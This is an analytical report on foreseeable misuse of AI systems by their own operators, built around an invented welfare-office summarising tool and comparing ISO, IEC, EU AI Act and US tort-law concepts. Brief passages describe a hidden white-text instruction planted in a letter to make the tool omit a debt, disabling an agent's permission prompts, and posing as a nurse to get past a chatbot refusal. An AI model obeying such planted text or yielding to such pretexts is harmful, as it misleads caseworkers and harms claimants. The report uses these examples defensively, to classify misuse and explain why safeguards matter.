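# Designing AI systems against foreseeable misuse by their own legitimate operators

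## Developers, operators and the uses a system is made for

Foreseeable misuse of an AI system is use that its developer did not intend but could have predicted from the way people ordinarily behave. People who misuse a system in this sense are entitled to run it and mean no harm. For example, a driver might answer messages while the car steers, or a hospital might buy a tool made for adults and use it on children. Manufacturers of machinery and household goods have had to plan for such misuse for decades, and lawmakers now expect something similar of companies that build AI. How much they can reasonably expect is open to dispute, because a developer controls a system's design but has very little control over what happens where other people use it.

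### The parties and their names

In an invented example that later sections return to, a public office that pays out welfare benefits buys an AI tool that summarises case files. A file may run to a hundred pages of forms, letters and medical notes, and the tool reduces it to one page. According to the instructions, the summary is meant to help caseworkers find things in the file, which they must still read before deciding a claim.

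The developer is the company that built the tool and set its intended use. The benefits office is a deployer, an organisation that puts a system to work. Each caseworker is an individual operator. The claimants are bystanders, who don't operate the tool but can lose their income if a summary is wrong. On the road, bystanders are usually pedestrians or people in other cars, and the operator may also get hurt.

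An AI system can affect many bystanders who have no part in running it. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the testing organisation ETS used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sat an English test on someone else's behalf. Two members of staff had to agree before a flagged test counted as invalid. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings, the reviewers declared more than half of those invalid, and the British government cancelled thousands of immigrants' visas based on the results. ETS was the deployer, its reviewers were the individual operators, and the test-takers were the bystanders who bore the consequences.

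One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, as Hoffmann points out, but if it built a customer-service chatbot for an insurer, the insurer would be the deployer and its customers would be the users. Sometimes there is no deployer. A private motorist who switches on driver assistance, for example, is an operator but does not act for an organisation.

The word "operator" means different things in legal and technical documents. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses it as a collective term for the provider (the Act's word for the developer), the product manufacturer, the deployer, the importer, the distributor and the provider's authorised representative. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis of these definitions, also treats it as a collective concept. AI laboratories use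 narrower terms, which differ from one company to another. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses "operators" for the companies and individuals that reach Claude through its programming interface, usually to build products, and "users" for the people who talk to those products. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a document of the same kind, uses "developer" for the customer Anthropic calls an operator.

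If the firm behind the benefits tool had built it on a model rented from a laboratory, the firm would be a provider under the EU's AI Act, an operator in Anthropic's terminology and a developer in OpenAI's. In this report, the firm is the developer because it decides what the tool is for. "Operator" has its everyday sense of any person or organisation that legitimately runs or uses an AI system, from the benefits office to a single caseworker. It also includes the private motorist, whom the AI Act's term "deployer" leaves out because it does not cover personal, non-professional use.

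### Intended use, and products that hardly have one

Identifying misuse requires some idea of proper use. The international standards body ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, give a general definition of intended use in Guide 51, their manual for people who draft safety standards. The current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines it as use that follows the information supplied with a product or, where there is no such information, generally understood patterns of usage.

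The AI Act ties a system's intended use more closely to the developer. The European Commission's text defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as the provider describes it in the instructions, technical documentation and promotional or sales material. If the brochure for the benefits tool showed a team leader ranking claimants by their likelihood of fraud, the developer could hardly rely on a line in the manual that confines the tool to summaries. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), had already counted publicity among the supplier's information that determines the intended use.

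The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), from the law firm White & Case, criticizes the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or a third party determines it. On the text alone, this criticism seems too harsh, since the Act's separate definition of intended purpose names the provider. It is stronger when several companies have helped build one product and each has described it differently.

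That situation is common because an AI product usually has layers. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, and the system is what people use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists some of what surrounds the model in OpenAI's products, including monitoring, enforcement of usage policies, and features such as memory and custom instructions. In the benefits tool, the page layout, the link back to the original file and the notice above each summary all belong to the system. The developer can change any of them without changing the model, and many of the possible measures against misuse are made at the system level.

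Unlike a case-file summariser, a general-purpose model has no intended use that can be stated in a sentence. The AI Act defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to be built into many different products. In the European Commission's text, the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse refer only to AI systems, not to models. Hoffmann, discussing only malicious misuse, observes that developers of generative models struggle to anticipate everything people might do with them. Laboratories publish something closer to a list of outer limits than a statement of intended use. OpenAI, for example, rules out helping with mass surveillance or the creation of biological weapons, and aims within its safety limits to leave customers and users as free as possible to adapt the tool to their needs.

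Guide 51's fallback, which defines a product's intended use by generally understood patterns of usage, leaves little to call misuse when the product is a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Any sufficiently popular habit among them, from homework to medical questions, starts to look like an intended use. Misuse becomes easier to identify once someone builds a product with a narrower job. The builder also takes on part of the responsibility. Anthropic requires businesses that build on Claude to accept its usage policies and to take responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. The firm behind the benefits tool can state a purpose that the laboratory behind its model could not, and it can foresee departures from that purpose that the laboratory would have had to guess at.

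### Level 2 assistance and the operational design domain

Cars are a clear example of systems with a bounded purpose, and they supply much of the evidence on how people depart from it. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). A Level 2 system controls speed and steering continuously, but only under certain conditions, which SAE Update (2022), the society's magazine, describes as typically free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather. The driver handles everything else and supervises the system. Few Level 2 systems detect traffic lights, because the roads they are designed for have few or none. Some newer ones let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still supervise. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the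 vehicle is meant to do the whole driving task, within set conditions, without the driver's involvement.

Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains it as when and where a feature is designed to work. One feature may be designed for traffic jams on a freeway, and another for a single neighbourhood in good weather. The intended use of a Level 2 system therefore includes both its ODD and the driver's supervision. A driver can depart from the intended use of a system designed for motorways by using it on a city street full of traffic lights, or by watching a film while using it on a motorway. The intended use of the benefits tool has the same two parts. Its domain is summarising files for people who decide claims, and those people supervise it by reading the file.

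SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* adds a rule about roles that is useful well beyond cars. The system's design determines a person's role, whatever that person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting that role. The rule gives a fixed standard for judging conduct, but it leaves open whether the designer has given the driver a role that an ordinary person can keep up for three hours on an empty motorway.

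### Where the idea of foreseeable misuse comes from

Designers of machines met that difficulty long before designers of software did. Under the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, a manufacturer must analyse the risks of its product. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*, a short explanation from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety in standards, describes how that analysis starts with the use the manufacturer indicates, then adds abnormal situations such as faults, and then the use that people can be expected to make of the machine, which the directive calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Design to fail?* (Schaub and Badke-Schaub, 2024) gives everyday examples, such as an operator pressing the wrong button, someone running a machine in extreme weather, or a technician servicing it without switching it off properly. It classes all of these as human error, which is a looser term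 than the directive's. Pressing the wrong button, for example, is a slip, which the next section distinguishes from misuse.

Most later texts echo the definition of foreseeable misuse in Guide 51. In 1990 ISO/IEC described it as unintended use that may happen because the product's design induces it in combination with common human behaviour, or simply as a result of such behaviour. The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), dropped the reference to design and defined misuse as use in a way the supplier did not intend, but which may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". The 2014 edition keeps that phrase. The reference to design was useful, because a person who reads only the later wording could take misuse for a fact about users, which the designer merely has to forecast. The older wording allowed for the possibility that the designer had helped to cause it, for example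 by putting a polished summary on the first screen and the source file four clicks away.

The rest of the current Guide partly makes up for this. A joint working group that included ISO's consumer-policy committee prepared it, and the text reflects that emphasis on consumers. A note to the definition explains that predictable behaviour means the behaviour of all types of users, including children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The Guide acknowledges that many suppliers will feel their customers are not using the product as intended, but says designers should still take known human behaviour into account. It ranks safer design first among the remedies, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because people may not follow it. Another note says that in consumer safety the phrase "reasonably foreseeable use" increasingly covers both intended use and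 foreseeable misuse. The border between the two may matter little to someone designing a toaster, since both belong in the risk assessment.

Guide 51 is written for people who write standards and does not directly bind manufacturers. The AI Act is law, and its definition is close to the Guide's but adds interaction with other systems. In the European Commission's text, foreseeable misuse may result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. If the benefits office fed its summaries into a second program that scored claimants, the added words would cover that. The definition does not set out what the Act requires of developers and deployers, or when a manufacturer is liable in court.

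### Three kinds of misuse in one office

Six months after the benefits office bought its tool, some caseworkers have stopped opening the files because the summaries were good in the first weeks and the queue of claims is long. One morning a summary leaves out a doctor's letter, and a caseworker refuses a claim that the letter would have supported. This is overreliance, which means that an operator accepts a wrong output when they could have discovered the error. A caseworker who skips the file on a day when the summary happens to be right has taken a risk, but this isn't overreliance. It also isn't overreliance if a caseworker reads the whole file carefully and misses the letter because nobody scanned it, since reading the file could not have revealed the error.

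A manager in the same building starts using the summaries for another purpose, searching them for gaps and contradictions and sending the resulting names to the fraud investigators. The developer never designed or tested the tool for picking out suspects, so this is out-of-scope deployment, the use of a system for a task, population or setting outside its intended use. It can do harm even if the summaries are no worse than usual. For example, a summary might omit the reason for a two-year break in someone's employment. A caseworker with the file open can find the reason in a minute, but on the manager's list the omission makes an honest claimant look evasive.

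A notice above every summary tells the caseworker to check the source before deciding and to click a button to confirm. The same notice appears forty times a day, and everyone in the office clicks the button without reading it. The log then shows that every caseworker confirmed the check, though hardly any of them carried it out, so anyone who audits the office from its records will conclude that caseworkers are checking the sources.

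A caseworker who does not read the file will often skip the notice too, so the categories overlap in practice. They still need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not address the others. A better notice would not affect the manager, who searches the summaries in bulk and never sees it, while blocking bulk searches would stop the manager without changing the caseworkers' habits.

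## Misuse, mistake, abuse and attack

The caseworkers and the manager in the benefits office all misuse their tool, but none of them wants to harm a claimant. Some writers on AI policy use the word for very different people. Hoffmann, for example, reserves "AI misuse" for people who use a system for harmful ends against its developer's intentions, and would class the unread case file as a failure of human oversight. Engineers of cars and medical devices use "misuse" even when no one intends harm, and they divide such misuse into finer categories, though their schemes differ slightly.

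### What the SOTIF standards count as misuse

Car engineers distinguish between a part that fails and a part that works but isn't good enough. The ISO 26262 series of standards deals with faults, such as a brake controller that stops responding. But a camera can work as designed and still miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from such limitations, including the risk of drivers misusing a limited system.

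ISO's provisional specification *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2019) defines misuse as use of a system by a human in a way its manufacturer did not intend, and adds that it can result from overconfidence in the system's performance. The specification treats deliberate alterations of the system separately, as "feature abuse", and excludes them from its scope. The definition of misuse does not depend on whether the driver knew better, so a driver who watches a film at the wheel is misusing the car whether or not they have read the manual.

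Three years later, ISO (2022) replaced the specification with a full standard, ISO 21448. Its definition of misuse is much the same, except that it also excludes use intended to cause harm. The more important change is to the scope, which now defines feature abuse as "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". The 2019 wording required engineers to consider only what someone had done to the system, but they must now also judge how clearly the action violated its intended use.

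Suppose a driver switches on Level 2 assistance and climbs into the back seat. In 2019 this was misuse, because the driver had altered nothing, and the manufacturer had to consider it if it was reasonably foreseeable. Since 2022 the manufacturer can argue that it is feature abuse and therefore outside the standard's scope. The new edition also keeps the older exclusion of deliberate alterations, so the change can only remove borderline conduct from the scope.

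How much the exclusion removes depends on the word "clearly", which the standard's list of definitions does not explain. The exclusion can't cover every deliberate breach of the instructions, because ISO's examples of misuse include deliberate acts, such as a driver activating a system outside the operational design domain given in the manual and a passenger unbuckling a seat belt while the car drives itself. The Danish standards body's catalogue entry for a late draft, *Road vehicles*, gives an example of feature abuse in which a substitute hand fools the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. The published scope has no such example, perhaps because the committee found it too obvious or could not agree on it.

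A narrow reading of "clearly" seems better, because a broad one would let a manufacturer drop any habit, however common, from its safety analysis by forbidding it in the manual. ISO lists the 2022 edition as due for revision, so the wording may change.

### Direct and indirect misuse

ISO 21448 also sorts misuse by its place in the chain of events that leads to harm. The chain starts with a functional insufficiency, a gap in the system's specification or a limit of its technology. The insufficiency may have no effect for years until some circumstance on the road, called a "triggering condition", activates it and the car behaves hazardously. People get hurt if someone is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

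Direct misuse can be the triggering condition or part of one. In ISO's example, a driver turns on a function meant for motorways in a town, and the car fails to detect and react to a stop sign. The car could never handle stop signs, but it would not have encountered one on a motorway.

Indirect misuse makes a system's hazardous behaviour harder to control, or the resulting accident worse, but it cannot cause that behaviour. A driver who falls asleep while a hands-free motorway assistant is steering does not affect how the car detects its surroundings, but won't be able to correct its steering errors. A passenger without a seat belt does not affect the car's behaviour, but will suffer worse injuries in a crash.

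A longer example in the standard concerns a motorway assistant with a camera that monitors the driver. One condition triggers a weakness in the car's road sensing, and the car takes a wrong path. Another condition, perhaps low sun shining into the lens, triggers a weakness in the driver camera, which fails to detect that the driver is looking elsewhere. Harm requires both conditions to occur while the driver is inattentive.

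ISO counts the failure of the driver camera as itself a functional insufficiency. In 2019 it listed foreseeable misuse as a source of risk separate from functional insufficiencies. Its 2022 definition of SOTIF mentions only insufficiencies, but these include a system's inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect and mitigate it. An engineer who finds that the driver was asleep therefore still has to explain why the car did not prevent this or respond to it.

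In the benefits office, overreliance is indirect misuse. The doctor's letter is missing from the summary whether or not the caseworker opens the file, but by opening it the caseworker could find the letter and correct the omission. Giving the tool files in a language its developer had never tested would be direct misuse if the summaries then left out half the documents.

The manager's search for fraud suspects is harder to classify because it doesn't make the summaries worse. Indirect misuse is the closest fit, since an omission that a caseworker could have corrected now starts an investigation. The definitions are hard to apply here because ISO wrote them for machines that move. A car on the wrong path is dangerous in itself, but text does harm only through how people use it.

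Some engineers use the word "misuse" much more broadly. In *Simulation-based application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse*, Patel and Jung (2025) describe a driving-simulator test in which the car asks the driver to take over. They count it as foreseeable misuse if the driver takes longer than 1.77 seconds to react, or then steers too far or not far enough. By this definition, a driver who reacts in two seconds has misused the car, even though they may have done everything the manufacturer asked.

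### Slips, violations and abnormal use

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason offered a way to separate slowness and clumsiness from misuse. A slip is a sound plan badly carried out, as when a caseworker means to click "approve" but clicks "refuse". A lapse is a failure of memory, as when the caseworker means to open the file but answers the telephone and forgets. In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is wrong, for example because the caseworker wrongly believes that the summary covers every document. A violation is a deliberate departure from a practice that keeps a hazardous system safe, as when the caseworker knows the file must be read but skips it because forty people are waiting. Reason treated sabotage separately because most people who break safety rules don't intend any damage.

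Foreseeable misuse includes mistakes about what a system is for or how far to trust it, and many violations. It excludes slips and lapses, because the operator was trying to use the system properly. A driver's slow takeover is therefore an error, but it counts as misuse if the driver was slow because they were watching a film. Developers have to plan for both errors and misuse, but with different measures. For example, moving two buttons apart prevents an operator from pressing the wrong one by accident, but it doesn't help with a caseworker who no longer opens case files.

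Medical device makers use another pair of terms. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the current text of the usability standard IEC 62366-1, divides use into normal and abnormal, and counts errors as normal use. This makes errors part of what the manufacturer must design for. MedDeviceGuide, a handbook for manufacturers, defines a "use error" as an action or omission that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It calls use errors design failures. IEC is more careful in its 2020 amendment, noting that they can often indicate flaws in the interface. IEC's position is easier to defend, since people also make errors with well-designed equipment.

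An earlier edition of the standard divided use errors into finer classes. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device regulation, the classes led to arguments. Someone who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit, for example, may not have looked properly or may not have known that there were two units. The 2015 edition dropped the classes, though the institute concedes that the remedies may differ. Developers of AI tools have the same difficulty with their logs. They can't tell from the benefits tool's log whether a caseworker who skipped the check forgot it, misunderstood it or ignored it.

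The IEC defines abnormal use as deliberate use that goes against normal use and whose risk the manufacturer has no further reasonable way to control through the interface. Its examples are sabotage, reckless use and deliberate disregard of safety information. The Johner Institute adds the example of a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they keep distracting people. The institute also says it doesn't know why the committees included controllability in the definition.

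The condition is still useful because it stops a manufacturer from calling conduct abnormal when a reasonable change to the interface could prevent it. ISO 21448 attaches no such condition to feature abuse. But the condition also leaves a gap, because deliberate misuse that the interface could prevent isn't abnormal, and it is awkward to call it an error. The US FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) deals with such misuse more directly. Its use-related hazards include any inappropriate use, such as a bad habit, that the manufacturer anticipated and could have made safer but didn't. Medtec China's *Why Human Factors Terminology Needs Updating* says that American and international definitions of abnormal use differ so much that manufacturers can't tell what their usability testing must cover.

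Conduct that the usability standard does not cover may still fall under ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices. According to the Johner Institute, foreseeable misuse under ISO 14971 may be deliberate or unintentional, and it includes foreseeable abnormal use. One of the institute's examples is a patient who shares a blood lancet with relatives, although the instructions say that lancets are for single use. Risk managers have to address this misuse, even though usability engineers do not.

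These definitions all describe what users do. The human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley also included the people who choose and design the machine. Their *Humans and Automation* (1997) defines "use" as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, and "disuse" is neglect of it, commonly after too many false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. If the head of the benefits office halved the staff because the summaries save time, and those who remained could no longer read the files, that would be abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. Reason described a similar idea, latent errors, which are decisions by designers and managers whose ill effects appear only later, often through someone else's mistake.

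The table applies each scheme to the same conduct, in some cases outside the field for which its authors wrote it.

| Conduct | ISO 21448 (2022) | IEC 62366-1 | Reason | Parasuraman and Riley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator presses the wrong button | Misuse or an interface problem | Use error | Slip | No term |
| An operator comes to trust the system and stops checking it | Indirect misuse | Use error, or abnormal use if deliberate and beyond interface control | Mistake or violation | Misuse |
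| A driver knowingly uses a motorway system in town | Direct misuse, unless the violation is "clear" | Abnormal use, if beyond interface control | Violation | Misuse |
| A technician disables alarms that keep going off | Excluded as a deliberate alteration | Abnormal use, if beyond interface control | Violation | Disuse |
| A manager automates a job and leaves nobody time to supervise it | No term | No term | Latent error | Abuse |
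| Someone uses the system to hurt people | Excluded | Abnormal use | Sabotage | No term |

"Abuse" is the most confusing of these terms because its definitions conflict. ISO uses it only for acts by people who use or tamper with a system, while Parasuraman and Riley use it only for acts by people who design or deploy one. The ISO sense is more useful for separating deliberate violations from ordinary misuse, as long as nobody takes it to mean that designers are blameless.

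### Where attack begins

ISO refers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This separation makes practical sense because an attacker studies the defence and changes tactics, while a driver who dozes off isn't trying to beat the camera. A camera that detects closed eyes this year will therefore probably detect them next year.

One event can involve both an attack and overreliance. Suppose a claimant hides white text in a letter, instructing the benefits tool to leave a debt out of its summary. The claimant, who has no right to run the tool, is attacking it. A caseworker who accepts the summary without opening the file is still overrelying on it. Better filtering of hidden text would stop the attack, but the caseworker would still miss omissions that nobody had planted.

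Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm between the accidental and the malicious, and notes that people often attack AI systems in order to misuse them afterwards. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask separately whether the person meant harm, whether they knew the rule, and whether they altered the system.

### Four hard cases

A driver hangs a weight on the steering wheel to silence an alert that asks for hands on the wheel. The driver means no harm but must know the rule, since the alert repeats it. It is debatable whether this alters the system, because the software is unchanged but the sensor now measures a weight instead of a hand. It is therefore unclear how to classify the act under the 2019 wording. Under the 2022 wording it is abuse, because its only purpose is to defeat a safeguard. The substitute hand described in the draft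 is nearly the same trick.

IEC's question about reasonable control would still apply. If a camera that tracks the driver's eyes would have defeated the weight at modest cost, the conduct was within the manufacturer's reasonable control. How often the alert bothers attentive drivers also matters, because an irritating safeguard gives people a reason to get round it.

Suppose an engineer uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files and running commands, and turns off the permission prompts that appear before each step. The engineer knows what the prompts are for and means no harm, but wants to save time. Asking whether the engineer altered the system gives a poor answer here if the question is taken literally. Changing the setting does alter how the system operates, but if the developer provided that setting, the developer also built the version that runs without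 prompts.

What the developer has said about the switch matters more. If the instructions restrict it to an isolated test machine and the engineer uses it on a live customer database, that is predictable misuse. Rewriting the agent's code to remove prompts that have no switch would be abuse.

A doctor asks a general-purpose chatbot about the dose of a drug. The doctor intends no harm and does not alter the system, and there may be no rule against asking. If the developer excludes clinical decisions from the chatbot's intended use, the question is out-of-scope use. If the developer advertises help with medical questions, it is hard to call the question misuse. In either case, relying on a wrong dose that a reference book would have corrected is overreliance.

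Medicine has long accepted some deliberate use of products outside their stated purpose. The Johner Institute describes off-label use, in which doctors give a treatment to patients its maker did not intend it for. The doctors take responsibility because they judge that withholding the treatment would be riskier. The institute would still class this as foreseeable misuse, so misuse in the technical sense can be the right choice.

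The last case is a chatbot user who rewords a request until the chatbot answers. The user alters nothing, and often doesn't know the rule, because a refusal may come without a reason or may be an error. A nurse who is refused information about lethal doses, then gets it by explaining that the question is about preventing overdoses, has simply used the chatbot well. Someone who understands why the chatbot refused and pretends to be a nurse to get past the refusal is abusing the system, even if only out of curiosity, and is attacking it if the aim is to poison somebody.

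These people may type almost identical words, so a developer who sees only the conversation will sometimes misclassify it. The number of attempts is weak evidence on its own, because ten rewordings may come from a persistent attacker or from an honest user whom the system keeps misunderstanding.

### Whose intention defines misuse

The standards bodies all define misuse relative to what the manufacturer or supplier intended. Critics can fairly object that this lets the developer decide what counts as misuse. A company that defines its intended use narrowly turns more of its customers into misusers, and after an accident the word implies that the customer was at fault. A change in ISO's overview of the causes of hazards gives this objection some support. In 2019 ISO grouped foreseeable misuse with bad interface design, among causes that lie in the system. The 2022 edition lists it as an external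 factor, along with attacks and the weather.

The usual reply is that a developer's intentions are not private. The AI Act takes the developer's advertising into account, and under ISO 14971 the intended use depends on the specifications, instructions and information that the manufacturer provides.

Default settings should be treated the same way, although the standards' definitions do not mention them. Most people keep a product's defaults, and the developer knows this. The benefits tool puts the source file four clicks away, which comes close to encouraging users to decide from the summary. The argument is weaker when the deployer has changed a default, as when an office removes the link to the source file, because the deployer made that choice.

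ISO also concedes, in a note to the 2022 edition, that the behaviour a developer specifies may not match what drivers expect, and it treats a system's inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse as a shortcoming of the system. Both points count against using the label to blame the user. They don't fully answer the objection, because the developer usually carries out the safety analysis and so is the first to decide whether a habit is misuse, which it must plan for, or abuse, which it may leave out. An outsider can check that decision only if the developer records which habits it excluded and why.

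## What makes misuse foreseeable

A developer can only plan for misuse that it can foresee. The company behind the benefits tool might accept that it could have foreseen caseworkers no longer reading files, but insist that nobody could have foreseen a manager searching the summaries for fraud suspects. Whether that excuse is valid depends on what the company had to foresee, in how much detail, and how much it should have known about the offices using its tool.

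### Three tests

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour", and a later clause requires drafters of standards to consider unintended uses that are predictable from the collective experience of a product's users. A designer who has never met a caseworker therefore can't use a failure to imagine some misuse as an excuse if caseworkers' collective experience makes it predictable.

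Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act treats a departure from a system's intended purpose as foreseeable misuse if it may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act as it stood in July 2026, has the same wording. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use in the instructions. If the instructions for a file-summarising tool require caseworkers to open the file before deciding a claim, a caseworker who relies on the summary alone departs from the intended purpose, even though the tool is meant to summarise files.

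"Readily" in the Guide suggests behaviour that a designer could predict without much effort, while "reasonably" in the Act can include behaviour that a careful company would discover by looking. The Act's wording is less clear about interactions with other systems. "Reasonably foreseeable" must limit these too, since the Act is defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but on a literal reading it might apply only to human behaviour, so that any interaction with another program would count, however bizarre.

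In tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injury, courts look mainly at the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes how American courts handle negligence claims, which allege a failure to take reasonable care. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, and most state courts consider foreseeability at this point. A jury then decides whether the defendant breached that duty, considering how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The jury also decides proximate cause, which depends on whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk the defendant created.

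| Test | What must be foreseeable | When it matters most | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | Human behaviour, in light of users' collective experience | During design | Drafters of standards and designers |
| AI Act, Article 3(13) | Human behaviour or interaction with other systems | Before sale and during use | The provider, subject to regulators |
| US negligence law | The general type of harm, and often who suffers it | After an injury | A judge on duty, a jury on breach and proximate cause |

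The tests can give different results for the same event. The manager's list of suspects may be a surprising use, but it leads to an ordinary type of harm, in which an honest person loses money because a summary left something out. Conversely, caseworkers will predictably paste summaries into emails, but it is much less predictable that one of those emails will reveal a claimant's new address to a violent former partner.

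### How broadly to describe the event

Every event has many true descriptions. Here are four of the wrongful refusal in the benefits office, from the broadest to the narrowest:

- Somebody loses out because an AI system made an error.
- A caseworker relies on an incomplete summary and refuses a valid claim.
- Caseworkers with a long queue stop opening files after a few good weeks, and one of them refuses a claim because the summary left out medical evidence.
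- A caseworker covering for a sick colleague refuses a claim on a Tuesday because the summary left out a cardiologist's letter whose heading the scanner had cut off.

Any developer could foresee that an AI error would harm someone, but not that the harm would involve the sick colleague and the cropped heading. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to emphasize the particular chain of events. Which description a court accepts often determines whether it finds the harm foreseeable.

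Both sides can be right. Suppose that 5,000 independent chains of events could each end in a wrongful refusal, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring at a given office in a given year. The developer can truthfully say that the chain that did occur was almost impossible. But the chance that at least one chain occurs at that office in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000, or about 5%. A developer with a hundred such offices as customers should expect wrongful refusals at about five of them every year.

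Abungu considers an AI agent that schedules operations at a hospital and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, causing the patient's death. Some courts, such as New York's, examine the particular facts when deciding whether there was a duty. In those courts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unpredictable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and the case might end before a jury heard it. Abungu proposes that the judge ask only whether the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of such an agent caused a personal injury. The family would then easily establish a duty, and the jury would consider the details.

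This proposal would not help the claimant in the benefits office. It covers only highly autonomous agents and personal injury, and a lost benefit payment is an economic loss.

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, raises the same difficulty with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The car's software may not have learned to deal with jaywalkers at all, or, Rane suggests, its training data may have contained no jaywalkers with red hair. A company that pleaded ignorance of red-headed jaywalkers would sound absurd, probably because no engineer would design a precaution just for them.

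That suggests matching the description to the precaution that the developer allegedly should have taken. A tool that made caseworkers open the file before deciding would guard against a missing cardiologist's letter or a missing payslip, on any day of the week, so the description can leave out the type of document and the day. "Harm from an AI error" is still too broad, because no single precaution would guard against all of it.

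In the manager's case, the missing precaution is a limit on bulk searches, so the question is whether the developer could foresee that an office would use searchable summaries to pick people out. It probably could, since any office that pays out money worries about fraud. A weakness of this method is that the injured person's lawyer chooses the precaution after the event, when it is obvious which one would have helped.

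### What the developer knew or could have found out

Much of the legal writing on AI and foreseeability concerns systems that surprise their makers. Abungu argues that developers chose complex models for their accuracy, accepting that they would be harder to interpret and predict, and should not escape liability because of that unpredictability. This argument is less convincing where no simpler model could do the task. Abungu's alternatives include decision trees and rule-based systems, which could hardly summarise a hundred pages of letters and medical notes.

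The opacity of its model is a weak defense for a developer facing a complaint about misuse. The developer can foresee overreliance on the benefits tool without understanding the model's inner workings, because it only needs to know that summaries sometimes omit things and that busy people stop checking.

Some human habits have been publicly known for decades. Rane recalls that people confided their innermost thoughts to ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, even though it was simple. Rane concludes that developers should expect people to assume that AI systems understand the world much as humans do, and should account for this in their safety tests.

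Other uses become foreseeable only with experience. Suppose an office asks the benefits tool's support desk how to export the names of everyone with a gap in their employment. A month later, the usage logs show a second office running hundreds of similar searches a night, and a charity complains about a third office. The developer may have had a good excuse for not anticipating this use when it released the tool, but it has none when it ships the next version. As Abungu explains, negligence depends on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Later knowledge can therefore make it careless to leave the tool unchanged, though it can't make the original release careless.

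Incidents with other companies' products can also make misuse foreseeable. Rane describes an AI tool that its makers trained to assist with bail decisions. Sellers later marketed it for sentencing and for predicting reoffending, and journalists found racially biased results in those uses. Anyone who sells software to public agencies could learn from this case that a tool made for one decision may be used for another.

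If a developer were liable only for misuse it actually knew about, its safest course would be never to read its logs. Rane's "foreseeability paradox" is that the companies best able to discover how their systems might cause harm have the least incentive to investigate. A "should have known" standard weakens the incentive to avoid investigating, because a court can hold a company to what a reasonable search would have found. Rane would also require makers of closed systems to investigate their systems' behavior and publish the results. Under this proposal, courts would presume that an AI system is less predictable than a person unless its developer produced evidence to the contrary.

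Rane's claim that the makers of the leading closed models publish no such tests is out of date, since the large laboratories now release safety evaluations with their main models. But these evaluations reveal little about what a benefits office will be doing with a model after six months. The definition of post-market monitoring in Article 3 of the AI Act, which Eduverse reproduces, comes closer to addressing this. It covers everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems to find out whether they need correcting.

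A duty to look for misuse is open to fair objections. Benefits files contain medical records, and an office may have good reason to stop the developer from reading its staff's searches. A developer that investigates thoroughly also creates documents that an injured person's lawyer can use against it. Rane suggests that developers who share what they find should be protected from liability, at least in extraordinary or low-risk cases. The protection would have to be narrow, or a developer could gain immunity by publishing a long list of misuses and doing nothing about them.

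### Judging foresight after the event

Jurors and incident reviewers already know what happened when they judge what a developer could have foreseen. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested how such knowledge affects judgement. Students read a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group did not know how the war had ended. Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had occurred. On average, the uninformed students put the probability of a British victory at about 34%, while those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57%.

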